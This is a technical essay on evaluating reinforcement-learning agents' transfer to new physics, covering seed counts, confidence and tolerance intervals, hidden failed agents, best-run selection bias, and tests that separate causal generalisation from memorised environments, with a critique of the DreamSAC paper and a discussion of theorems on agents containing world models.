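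### Comparing methods on the same contexts

Two methods should be compared on the same test contexts, so that neither benefits from an easier set. With the standard deviations above and five seeds each, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of about 77. If each method had its own random set of 20 contexts, the standard error would be 91.

Shared contexts remove only the difficulty that affects both methods equally, not the variation between seeds. Giving both methods the same seed number does little to reduce that variation, because the two agents may start with the same weights but soon collect different experience. In the example, a difference would have to reach about 178 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

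*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) proposes choosing the number of seeds by power analysis, which calculates how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Here, about 7 seeds per method give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 200, and about 25 give the same chance for a difference of 100. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for the difference instead of a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". An interval from −80 to 280 shows that both the size and the direction of the difference are still uncertain, which "no significant difference" might hide.

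Pairing is more powerful when the same agents are measured in both conditions, as they are for the generalisation gap. The experimenter can calculate the gap for each agent and then average the gaps. If each agent's overall ability affects its training and test scores equally, it cancels out, and the standard error of the gap is only about 14 with 20 contexts in each set. This advantage disappears if agents that perform equally well in training perform very differently in the test.

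Results from five seeds can be misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a standard algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found that the groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

Such a result should be rare if the split is random and the test is valid. But there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and separating the best five from the worst five would typically give a p-value of about 0.003, even with only one final score per run. The experiment therefore shows that identical methods can look different, but not how often they do.

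### Bootstrap intervals and interquartile means

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. The experimenter draws five agents at random with replacement from the five trained agents, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates their average return. After 10,000 repetitions, the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the averages is the confidence interval.

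Agarwal and colleagues developed a version for benchmarks such as Atari games, where each game has its own trained agents, so it resamples the runs independently for each game. In a transfer test, however, each agent is tested in all 20 contexts, and resampling each context independently would ignore the relationship between that agent's results. In the example, this would give a standard error of about 16 instead of 55. The experimenter should therefore resample whole agents, keeping each agent's results together. If the contexts are also a random sample, the experimenter should resample them too.

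Agarwal and colleagues found that their intervals were reliable with as few as ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Ten runs on each of their 26 games gave them 260 independent training runs, whereas a transfer test with ten seeds has only ten. With five seeds, a bootstrap over whole agents would typically give about ±95 in the example, compared with the ±152 above, which is too narrow because bootstrapping cannot compensate for having so few agents.

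The same study recommends the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each game and resampled from these runs. Medians remained very uncertain even with 50 runs, while interquartile means had much narrower uncertainty intervals.

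Discarding extreme scores makes sense when some games are trivial and others nearly impossible. It is riskier in a test of physical factors, where the extreme contexts may be the reason for the test. Five agents tested at 20 masses give 100 scores, and the interquartile mean discards the lowest 25. If every agent fails only at the five heaviest masses, it discards all 25 failures. It would also discard all 20 scores of a single agent that failed at every mass.

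Patterson and colleagues similarly object that leaving failed runs out of an average hides a real weakness of the method. They saw DQN, a common algorithm, occasionally fail catastrophically in nearly every environment they tried. In a simple landing game, for example, some DQN agents flew off and never came back.

### When the average hides a failed agent

The invented returns below come from two methods, each trained with five seeds on pendulums of up to 1.5 kg and then tested at 1.8 kg.

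| Seed | Method A, training | Method A, 1.8 kg | Method B, training | Method B, 1.8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 482 | 450 | 481 | 380 |
| 2 | 476 | 440 | 477 | 365 |
| 3 | 485 | 455 | 480 | 370 |
| 4 | 479 | 60 | 484 | 375 |
| 5 | 478 | 445 | 478 | 360 |
| Mean | 480 | 370 | 480 | 370 |

The two methods' means are equal, and nothing in the training returns distinguishes A's fourth agent from the others. If we drop the best and worst agents, as an interquartile mean of five scores would, A averages 445 and B averages 370. A then looks clearly better, even though one of its agents failed.

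The fixed balancing rule shows how such a failure could arise. With the default motor gain, length and gravity, a rule of strength K balances any pendulum lighter than K/2 kilograms. Suppose A's fourth agent learned a strength of 3.4, and the other four learned strengths between 3.7 and 4. All five can balance every training pendulum, but the fourth can't balance one that weighs 1.7 kg or more. The other four can balance a 1.8 kg pendulum because they learned higher strengths, which was partly due to chance.

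The spread between seeds doesn't always grow in unfamiliar physics. In PLATO's results on the hopper, it roughly doubled outside the training range when mass changed but shrank when friction changed, so the experimenter has to measure it separately in each set of contexts.

A performance profile shows what a single average leaves out. For every possible score τ, it gives the share of results above that score:

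F(τ) = (number of agent–context scores above τ) / (total number of scores)

At 1.8 kg, 80 per cent of method A's agents score above 400, and none of method B's do. When the threshold drops to 300, A's share stays at 80 per cent and B's rises to 100 per cent. The two curves cross, so the better method depends on whether the user cares more about high returns or about avoiding failures. A profile that combines many contexts doesn't show which masses caused the low scores.

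The standard deviation is a poor guide to such failures. For A at 1.8 kg, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation runs from 197 to 543, which excludes the failed agent and extends well above the best one. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in real data. They ran two algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about a third of the resulting distributions were consistent with a normal distribution. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed, but these runs fell outside one standard deviation of the mean.

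Tanaka and Mahmood instead recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and highlighting the actual learning curves at the 5th, 50th and 95th. They measured average return over all of training, with unchanged physics, so their results concern how reliably agents learn, not how well they transfer. Even so, in a swing-up test that uses PPO, some agents could fail to learn the task before any factor changes.

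Few experiments use enough seeds to measure these percentiles well. If 30 per cent of training runs fail, five runs will include no failures about 17 per cent of the time. Patterson and colleagues describe a case where about 5 per cent of runs fail, so ten runs would include no failures about 60 per cent of the time. They found 20 runs enough to show the variation in their example, but 20 runs would still include no failures about 36 per cent of the time. At this failure rate, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs.

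They also recommend tolerance intervals, which estimate the range of performance that contains a chosen share of the agents a method would produce. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, a tolerance interval does not shrink to zero as the number of seeds grows. Without assumptions about the distribution, the experimenter needs 46 agents to be 95 per cent confident that the range from worst to best contains at least 90 per cent of future agents. With five agents, there is a one-in-six chance that the next one will be worse than all of them.

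Reporting the worst agent and the worst context is still useful with few seeds, as long as the methods compared have the same number of agents and contexts, because a larger sample tends to have a lower minimum. Chance also affects the worst single result. With ten episodes and an episode standard deviation of 200, each agent's score in one context has a standard error of 63. Even if 100 such scores had the same true value, the lowest measured one would be about 160 below the average. Extra episodes do reduce this error, and the experimenter should retest the worst cases with new episodes.

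### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues reported that deep reinforcement learning studies usually used three to ten runs. Recent transfer studies still fall in that range. In 2025, Kwon and colleagues used three seeds in their main experiments, and the study on context sample enhancement trained ten policies per method. In 2026, Hamed, Naik and colleagues used six seeds in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. The table compares their reporting with that of five other studies from 2026.

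| Study | Training seeds | How it reports the results |
|---|---|---|
| Grooten and colleagues | 3 for racing, 5 for wind | Racing: mean and standard error |
| Jeong and colleagues | 5 | Mean and standard deviation |
| Usaratniwart and colleagues | 5 | Mean, standard deviation and significance tests |
| Hamed and colleagues | 6 | Best run only, for transfer |
| *Dynamic Context Scheduling* | 5, 8 or 10, depending on the task | Interquartile mean and quartiles |
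| Benad and colleagues | 10 | Score and 95 per cent confidence interval |

These papers are too few to represent the field, but they show why readers need to check what error bars measure before comparing them. For five agents whose averages have a standard deviation of 122, the bar could be ±122 if it shows the standard deviation, ±55 if it shows the standard error, or ±152 if it shows the confidence interval.

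*Dynamic Context Scheduling* tests each agent for 30 episodes per context and reports its performance at the end of training. Mráz and Biedenkapp explain that choosing the best point during training would require knowing how well the agent generalises, which an experimenter may not know in practice. They average each agent's scores over all contexts before calculating the interquartile mean. Averaging first keeps difficult contexts in the result, but with five seeds the interquartile mean then discards roughly half the agents.

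Selecting the best run is an old practice. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included tools to search for the best random seed. Henderson and colleagues criticised papers that reported only the top few of many trials.

Hamed and colleagues show the learning curves of all six seeds but say openly that they test only the best-performing run for transfer. They test it in 15 fixed contexts close to the default physics and 15 further away, with ten episodes in each, and conclude from the results that domain randomisation favours none of three algorithms. Reusing the same contexts for every algorithm makes the comparison fairer. However, their box plots show how one selected agent's returns vary between contexts and leave out the variation between seeds.

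Choosing the run with the highest test return favours methods whose returns vary more between seeds. Suppose two methods have the same average return, but the standard deviation between seeds is 120 for one and 40 for the other. The best of six runs will on average be about 152 above the mean for the first and 51 above it for the second, so the first method would appear about 100 points better. Hamed and colleagues appear to select by training return instead, which reduces the bias if training return only weakly predicts test return. But the transfer result is then close to that of one randomly chosen agent.

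A practical argument for testing the best run is that someone who deploys a robot will normally train several policies and use the best. The method under test is then "train six agents and select one", so six training runs count as one trial. To estimate how reliably this method works, the experimenter would need several independent groups of six, and would have to select an agent from each by the same rule, without using the test contexts.

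## Telling causal generalisation from memorised environments

A high return at an unseen mass has three possible explanations, even if it holds across 20 training seeds. The agents may have learned how mass acts, recalled a similar training environment, or learned one policy that works despite the change. These explanations often predict the same return but different commands, so an experimenter can often tell them apart by recording the agents' commands.

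### What each explanation predicts

Suppose three agents receive the pendulum's mass as an input and train at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 kg, with the default motor gain, length and gravity. Each agent balances the pendulum by opposing its lean with a certain strength. The first has learned how mass affects the pendulum and uses a strength of four times the mass. The second has memorised strengths of 2, 4 and 6 for the three training masses and uses the strength for the nearest training mass. The third always uses a strength of 4.

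The table shows their commands when the pendulum is momentarily still and leans 0.05 radians from upright.

| Mass (kg) | Smallest command that stops the fall | Learned relation | Recall | One tolerant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
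| 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At 1.3 kg all three agents keep the pendulum upright, but their commands already differ. At 2.5 kg the agent that relies on recall also passes an extrapolation test, because the strength it learned for 1.5 kg is more than that mass needs. The return distinguishes the agent that learned the relation from the other two only at 4 kg.

The three sets of commands form a sloping line, a staircase and a flat line when plotted against mass. Real policies produce less regular shapes, because a neural network may round off the steps and the best command need not be exactly proportional to mass. The experimenter should therefore compare the agent's commands with those of specialists in the same states. Each mass needs several specialists, because two equally good ones may balance the same pendulum with commands of different strengths.

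### Adding training contexts within a fixed range

The number of training contexts affects the three kinds of agent differently. An experimenter could train separate groups of agents on 2, 3, 5 and 11 masses, evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1.5 kg, giving each group the same total number of training steps. The experimenter would then test every group on the same masses, none of which any group had trained on, such as 0.57, 0.83 and 1.18 kg inside the range and 2.5 and 4 kg outside it.

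With two training masses, a mass inside the range can be up to 0.5 kg from the nearest one. With 3, 5 and 11 training masses, this maximum distance falls to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.05 kg. If the agents rely on recall, their returns inside the range should rise as the distance shrinks, and the worst returns should lie about midway between training masses. Their returns at 4 kg should not improve, because the nearest training mass is still the 1.5 kg one. If the agents learn the relation, returns should also rise outside the range once there are enough training masses to determine it. If they use one policy that tolerates different masses, the number of training masses should make little difference inside or outside the range.

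The result describes a training method rather than a single agent. With the same method, agents may memorise their environments when trained on three masses but learn something close to the true relation when trained on eleven. Agents trained on more masses also get fewer steps at each one, so the experimenter should check that returns on the training masses are equally high in every group.

### Changing one thing at a time

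Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered single elements of the video game Amidar before running trained agents in it, so that they could trace each failure to one change. In Amidar, the player moves along a grid of lines, scores the first time it crosses each line segment, and must avoid five enemies. The researchers built their own version of the game, which let them edit its internal state.

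The researchers changed the game's state in five ways: they added a line segment, marked one to four segments as already crossed, removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, or started the player elsewhere. None of the resulting states could have occurred in training. In one example, marking a single segment as crossed cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. When the researchers marked segments as crossed or changed the player's position, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without crossing any segments.

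Most of these tests were fair, because specialists trained with each change could still earn most of the ordinary agent's normal reward. They earned 94 per cent of it with an added segment, 90 per cent with a new starting position, 77 per cent with segments already crossed and 74 per cent with a moved enemy. With enemies removed, the specialist earned only 14 per cent. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so that specialist probably trained badly, and its score doesn't show what was achievable.

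Memorisation explains the failures well. The game was deterministic, the player always started in the same place, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable, so an agent could score highly by repeating one route. Agents that took 50 random actions at the beginning of each training episode, which varied the start, scored almost twice as much as the ordinary agent under all five kinds of change.

Witty and colleagues changed the state of the game but kept its rules the same. For a pendulum, this would mean starting it at an unfamiliar angle rather than changing its mass. Their method also works for causal factors if the experimenter changes one at a time, such as only the mass and then only the gravity. This shows which factor causes a failure, but it can't detect a rule that is wrong only when factors change together, such as one that adds the mass and gravity multipliers instead of multiplying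 them.

### Breaking a correlation

An agent can also succeed by relying on something that was only correlated with the factor in training. Suppose heavier training pendulums have stronger motors, with gains of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 for masses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 kg. A fixed strength of 4 then gives twice the torque needed to stop a fall at every mass, so the agent has no reason to learn about mass or gain.

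To test for this, the experimenter swaps the motors. The 1.5 kg pendulum with a gain of 2.5 needs a strength above 6, so it falls under the fixed rule. The 0.5 kg pendulum with a gain of 7.5 stays upright, so testing only this pairing would miss the problem. A second group of agents, trained on every pairing of these masses and gains, would show whether the method can handle the swapped motors at all.

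Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind with colour. Their agents controlled simulated bodies from camera images. Each task had two versions of the body, with different proportions and therefore different best policies. In training, one version was blue in 95 per cent of its episodes and the other was green in 95 per cent. In testing, the researchers reversed these colour frequencies.

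They compared a standard algorithm, SVEA, with a version trained to keep the numbers in its code separate. The added training penalises information in one number about the others beyond what its own previous value and the last action provide. This is meant to stop one number from representing both colour and shape. The table gives returns immediately after the reversal, with standard errors over five seeds.

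| Task | SVEA | SVEA with separated code |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 233 ± 25 | 746 ± 78 |
| Walking | 461 ± 51 | 794 ± 36 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 634 ± 123 | 940 ± 19 |
| Standing on one leg | 686 ± 171 | 826 ± 16 |

The improvement is clear on the first two tasks but well within the uncertainty on the last. SVEA already did worse on the rare pairings during training, and the reversal made those pairings common. This explains part of its loss on the pole task without misplaced reliance on colour.

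The higher returns show that the modified agents relied less on colour, but not that they learned how a limb's length affects its motion. Both bodies occurred in training, so an agent could recognise each by its shape and recall the matching behaviour. Running the agents on a third body, with proportions between or beyond those of the first two, would test whether they had learned the effect of limb length.

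### False values and swapped codes

If an agent receives factor values as input, an experimenter can change those values without changing the physics. For example, the pendulum's mass stays at 1 kg while the agent's input is set to 2 kg. At a lean of 0.05 radians, the agent that learned the relation doubles its command from 0.20 to 0.40. The agent that recalls memorised behaviour switches to its behaviour for 1.5 kg and gives 0.30, and the tolerant agent stays at 0.20.

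This may not show in the return, since a strength of 8 also balances a 1 kg pendulum. A false value that is too low has a visible effect. If the real mass is 1.5 kg and the agents receive 0.5 kg, the first two use a strength of 2, which is too weak, and the pendulum falls. This is evidence that they use the mass input. The tolerant agent ignores the input, so it keeps the pendulum upright. Such a test would be useful in the overlapping environments of the shared-hypernetwork study, where agents with and without the true values scored the same.

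If an agent infers a code from its recent motion, the experimenter can record codes during an episode with a 2 kg pendulum and insert them while the agent controls a 1 kg one. The experimenter has to replace the code at every step, or the encoder will soon restore the original. If the code carries the information about mass, the agent's commands should match those it gives in the same states with a real 2 kg pendulum.

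A swap can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to mass. For instance, the code may contain information about the pendulum's current speed, in which case a code from another moment would contradict the current state. Inserting codes from a different 1 kg episode is a control, because it disturbs the agent in the same way without changing the mass. Only the change in commands beyond that seen in the control counts as an effect of mass.

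### Settings that differ only on paper

Doubling the default pendulum's mass, damping and motor gain together leaves its motion unchanged, as its equation showed. An agent that infers the factors' effects from the motion should therefore give the same commands, but an agent that receives the factors' values as input may not.

Suppose the motor gain never varied in training and the agent learned to use a strength of four times the mass. If the experimenter doubles the mass, damping and gain, the agent uses a strength of 8, which still works. If the experimenter instead multiplies all three by 0.4, the agent uses a strength of 1.6. The motor then supplies less torque than gravity and the pendulum falls, even though it responds to the same actions exactly as the default pendulum does, and the agent balances that one easily.

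Passing this test proves little by itself, because a policy that ignores the factors also passes, as does an agent that matches the familiar motion to a training environment and repeats what worked there. The test is more useful alongside a second one in which the experimenter doubles mass and damping but not the gain. Fewer values change in the second test, but the motor is half as effective, so the agent needs an action twice as strong to get the same response.

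| Agent | Mass, damping and gain doubled | Only mass and damping doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the effects from motion | Same commands | Twice the strength |
| Receives the values and combines them correctly | Same commands | Twice the strength |
| Receives the values and uses mass alone | Twice the strength | Twice the strength |
| Ignores the factors | Same commands | Same commands |

An agent that relies on recall can still match the first two rows if its training included a pendulum with a similarly weak motor effect. This is less likely if the tested motor effect is midway between those in the training contexts, or outside their range.

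The method also works for a simulated walking robot. The experimenter multiplies every mass, inertia, spring stiffness, damping coefficient and motor strength by the same number, but leaves the friction coefficients unchanged because friction forces already grow with weight. Replaying the same series of commands on the original and scaled robots will show whether they are equivalent in the simulator. Rounding errors can grow once the feet hit the ground, so short replays are the fairest check.

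### Reading a factor out of the code and changing it

A code may contain information about mass that the policy never uses. To find out whether the information is there, an experimenter can fit a simple formula, called a probe, that estimates the mass from the code z:

estimated mass = w · z + d

Here w is a list of fitted weights and d is a fitted constant. The probe should be accurate in contexts that were not used to fit it. Xu and colleagues found the information for damping, but finding it is only the first step.

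The second step is to alter the code and watch the commands. To raise the estimated mass from m to m′ with the smallest possible change, the experimenter replaces z with

z′ = z + (m′ − m) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the policy uses this information as physics requires, its balancing strength should grow in proportion to m′. A policy that recalls separate environments should change abruptly at certain values, and one that ignores the information should not change. Random alterations of the same size show how much the commands change when the code is merely disturbed.

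Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, discuss an example from Othello. Li and colleagues had trained a language model to predict legal moves, and later work found that the state of the board could be computed from the model's internal activity with simple formulas. When researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. This happened even for boards outside the training distribution, which is hard to explain by recall of whole positions.

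With a pendulum, the probe can mislead if two factors have the same effect. If the agent encodes only the ratio of gain to mass, the probe still estimates mass well as long as the gain stays fixed. Altering this code would change the agent's commands correctly, but only because it changes the ratio, so the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that the agent represents mass separately.

### A claim to have learned physical law

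In March 2026, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DreamSAC*, claimed that success outside a training range showed knowledge of physical law. Their agent learns from camera images. It represents the scene by positions q and momenta p and learns a function H(q, p), called a Hamiltonian, that plays the part of the system's energy. The model then predicts motion from

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q + G(q) a

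where a is the command and G(q) is a learned description of how commands push the body. During 2 million steps of exploration without a task, the agent earns a reward for actions that change H, on the theory that doing work on a body reveals its physics.

Tang and colleagues varied torso mass, joint damping and contact friction together for a walker and a two-legged runner, the cheetah. They trained on the lower 80 per cent of the range and tested on the upper 20 per cent. From this test, they conclude that their agent "has not merely memorized the training distribution" but has learned the form of the dynamics.

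The main results, however, come after another 500,000 steps of training in the test setting. Separate results come from freezing the learned model and training a new policy only on its predictions. The comparison agent, DreamerV3 with RND, also learns a model of its environment but has no built-in physics, and it explores by seeking novelty. The returns are means and standard deviations over five seeds.

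| Agent | Walker | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with RND, frozen model | 34 ± 6 | 8 ± 1 |
| DreamSAC, frozen model | 67 ± 30 | 107 ± 45 |
| DreamerV3 with RND, after further training | 113 ± 33 | 103 ± 28 |
| DreamSAC, after further training | 232 ± 67 | 126 ± 57 |
| "Oracle", trained in the test setting from the start | 125 ± 36 | 80 ± 28 |

DreamSAC's clear advantage on the walker appears only after training in the test physics, so fast learning there explains it at least as well as knowledge acquired beforehand does. With a frozen model, the walker difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level. The cheetah result with a frozen model is better evidence of transfer, because the gap is large and further training adds little to it.

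The returns are also low. DreamSAC's walker averages 997 with familiar physics, so even the adapted agent loses more than three-quarters of its return. Comparison with a good specialist agent would show whether that loss was avoidable. The "oracle" was meant to be that specialist, but it scores below DreamSAC in all eight of the study's tests in unfamiliar conditions, so it can't be an upper limit. The paper also describes the oracle's training inconsistently, first as directly in the test setting and elsewhere as on the lower 80 per cent.

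Tolerance or recall, rather than causal generalisation, could still explain success in the test band. That band begins where the training band ends, so a policy suited to the heaviest, most damped training bodies may still work slightly beyond them. All three factors also change in the same direction, so a single habit, such as pushing harder, might help with all of them. Holding out the lower end of the range as well, and reporting each factor separately, would make this easier to check.

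Part of the physical claim conflicts with the model's equations. When the command is zero, the term G(q) a vanishes and H stays constant whatever function the network has learned. Tang and colleagues present a nearly constant H during a rollout without commands as evidence that the model discovered conservation of energy, but the equations guarantee it, apart from numerical error. A real damped joint loses energy even without a command. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to absorb friction into the command term. This means its equations have no proper place for two of the three factors in the test.

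The Hamiltonian structure may still be useful. In another test, with gravity at 1.5 times its training value, agents with the same structure but different exploration methods averaged 379 and 470 after further training, against 500 for DreamSAC and 168 for DreamerV3 with RND. Most of the advantage seems to come from the model, not the exploration. A more direct test of physical knowledge would compare H for the same motionless poses before and after the agent adapts to the stronger gravity. If H represents energy, the difference in H between high and low poses should grow by half relative to kinetic energy.

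### When low regret implies a causal model

Richens and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can't perform well without something equivalent to a causal model. Their theorem concerns regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The theorem applies to an environment made up of variables that influence one another, each with a finite number of values. Each intervention changes one variable without regard to the others. A mixture of two interventions carries out one with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q.

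The theorem makes two main assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward, although it may affect the reward directly. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves. For almost all environments that meet these assumptions, if the agent has zero regret under every mixture of interventions, its decisions determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence the reward. If the regret is small but not zero, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

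A small example shows how the proof works. A robot must choose a fast or slow gait before crossing a yard. Frost may cause ice, which the robot can't see. The fast gait earns a reward of 1 without ice and 0 with it, and the slow gait always earns 0.4. An observer knows these rewards and wants to learn p, the probability of ice after frost, from the robot's choices alone.

The observer tells the robot that there will be frost with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will have removed all the ice. The fast gait then earns 1 − qp on average. An optimal robot switches from fast to slow when this average equals 0.4, at q = 0.6/p. If the switch happens at q = 0.8, p must be 0.75.

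The observer also needs r, the probability of ice without frost. The robot is now told that with probability q there will be no frost, and that otherwise somebody will have covered the yard with ice. The fast gait then earns q(1 − r) on average. If the robot switches from slow to fast at q = 0.5, then 0.5(1 − r) equals the slow gait's 0.4, so r is 0.2. Ice therefore has probability 0.75 with frost and 0.2 without it, which shows that frost causes ice. The full proof recovers the other relations in a similar way, one variable at a time.

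If the robot's regret is up to 0.06, it may switch from fast to slow anywhere between q = 0.72 and 0.88, and the observer's estimate of p lies between 0.68 and 0.83. The model recovered from the choices is less precise, but it still rules out many possibilities.

A grid of test masses and gravities doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The proof needs the exact point at which the decision changes, and a few test values only bracket it. If the observer tried only q = 0, 0.5 and 1 when measuring p, the optimal robot's choices would show only that p is at least 0.6. The theorem also requires low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, including factors that stayed constant in training, whereas a typical grid changes one or two. Regret must also be low in each case, which a high average return can't establish.

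The first assumption is a more basic obstacle, because a pendulum's motor command changes the angle and speed that determine later rewards. Richens and Everitt state that their theorems don't cover Markov decision processes of this kind, but they expect the results can be extended. They also expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes implies partial causal knowledge. That is plausible, but the knowledge may be very limited. If a balancing rule with one fixed strength works well at every tested mass, its success shows only that all those masses lie below a certain limit.

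### Agents that generalise over goals

A later theorem, from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, does allow actions to change the environment. It applies to an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

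The proof gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. The choice carries information about which one is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices determine the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. Agents that must achieve goals with more steps therefore need a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes.

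This result concerns new goals under unchanged physics, so it can't show that an agent can predict the effects of a different gravity. Treating gravity as part of the state doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and no action can take a pendulum from normal to strong gravity. The theorem could apply separately to each value of gravity if there were finitely many states and the agent pursued enough goals at each value. But the agent might then have a separate model for every training value without any knowledge of how the dynamics depend on gravity, which would be a more sophisticated form of recall.

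### Whether the mechanism matters

If a robot will carry loads between 0 and 10 kg and works reliably throughout that range, its owner has little reason to care whether it learned about mass. A tolerant policy even has advantages over one that infers the load, because it works from the first step and can't infer the load wrongly.

Richens and colleagues trace this view to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from continual sensing and acting, without internal representations. They concede that results from agents trained without an explicit model largely support his argument. A pendulum policy that reacts to angle and speed is a modest example. Richens and Everitt mention a similar case outside control. AlphaFold predicts protein structures accurately, but a 2022 study found that it had not improved understanding of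 how proteins fold.

Random testing can support this position whether the agent relies on recall, tolerance or causal knowledge. If the agent succeeds in all 299 contexts drawn at random from those it will meet in use, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of the contexts it will meet in use.

It depends, however, on drawing the test contexts from the right distribution, and it permits failures concentrated in one rare combination. Testing every combination is rarely possible. With 14 factors, as in Kwon and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, even three values per factor give 4,782,969 contexts. Knowing how the agent uses the factors helps the experimenter choose which contexts to test. This knowledge also matters when conditions change after the tests. The agent that recalls training environments passes every test in the first table up to 2.5 kg,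 so an owner who then loads the pendulum to 4 kg would have seen no sign of a problem in those returns. The owner could have seen it in the agent's commands, which stop increasing at 1.5 kg.
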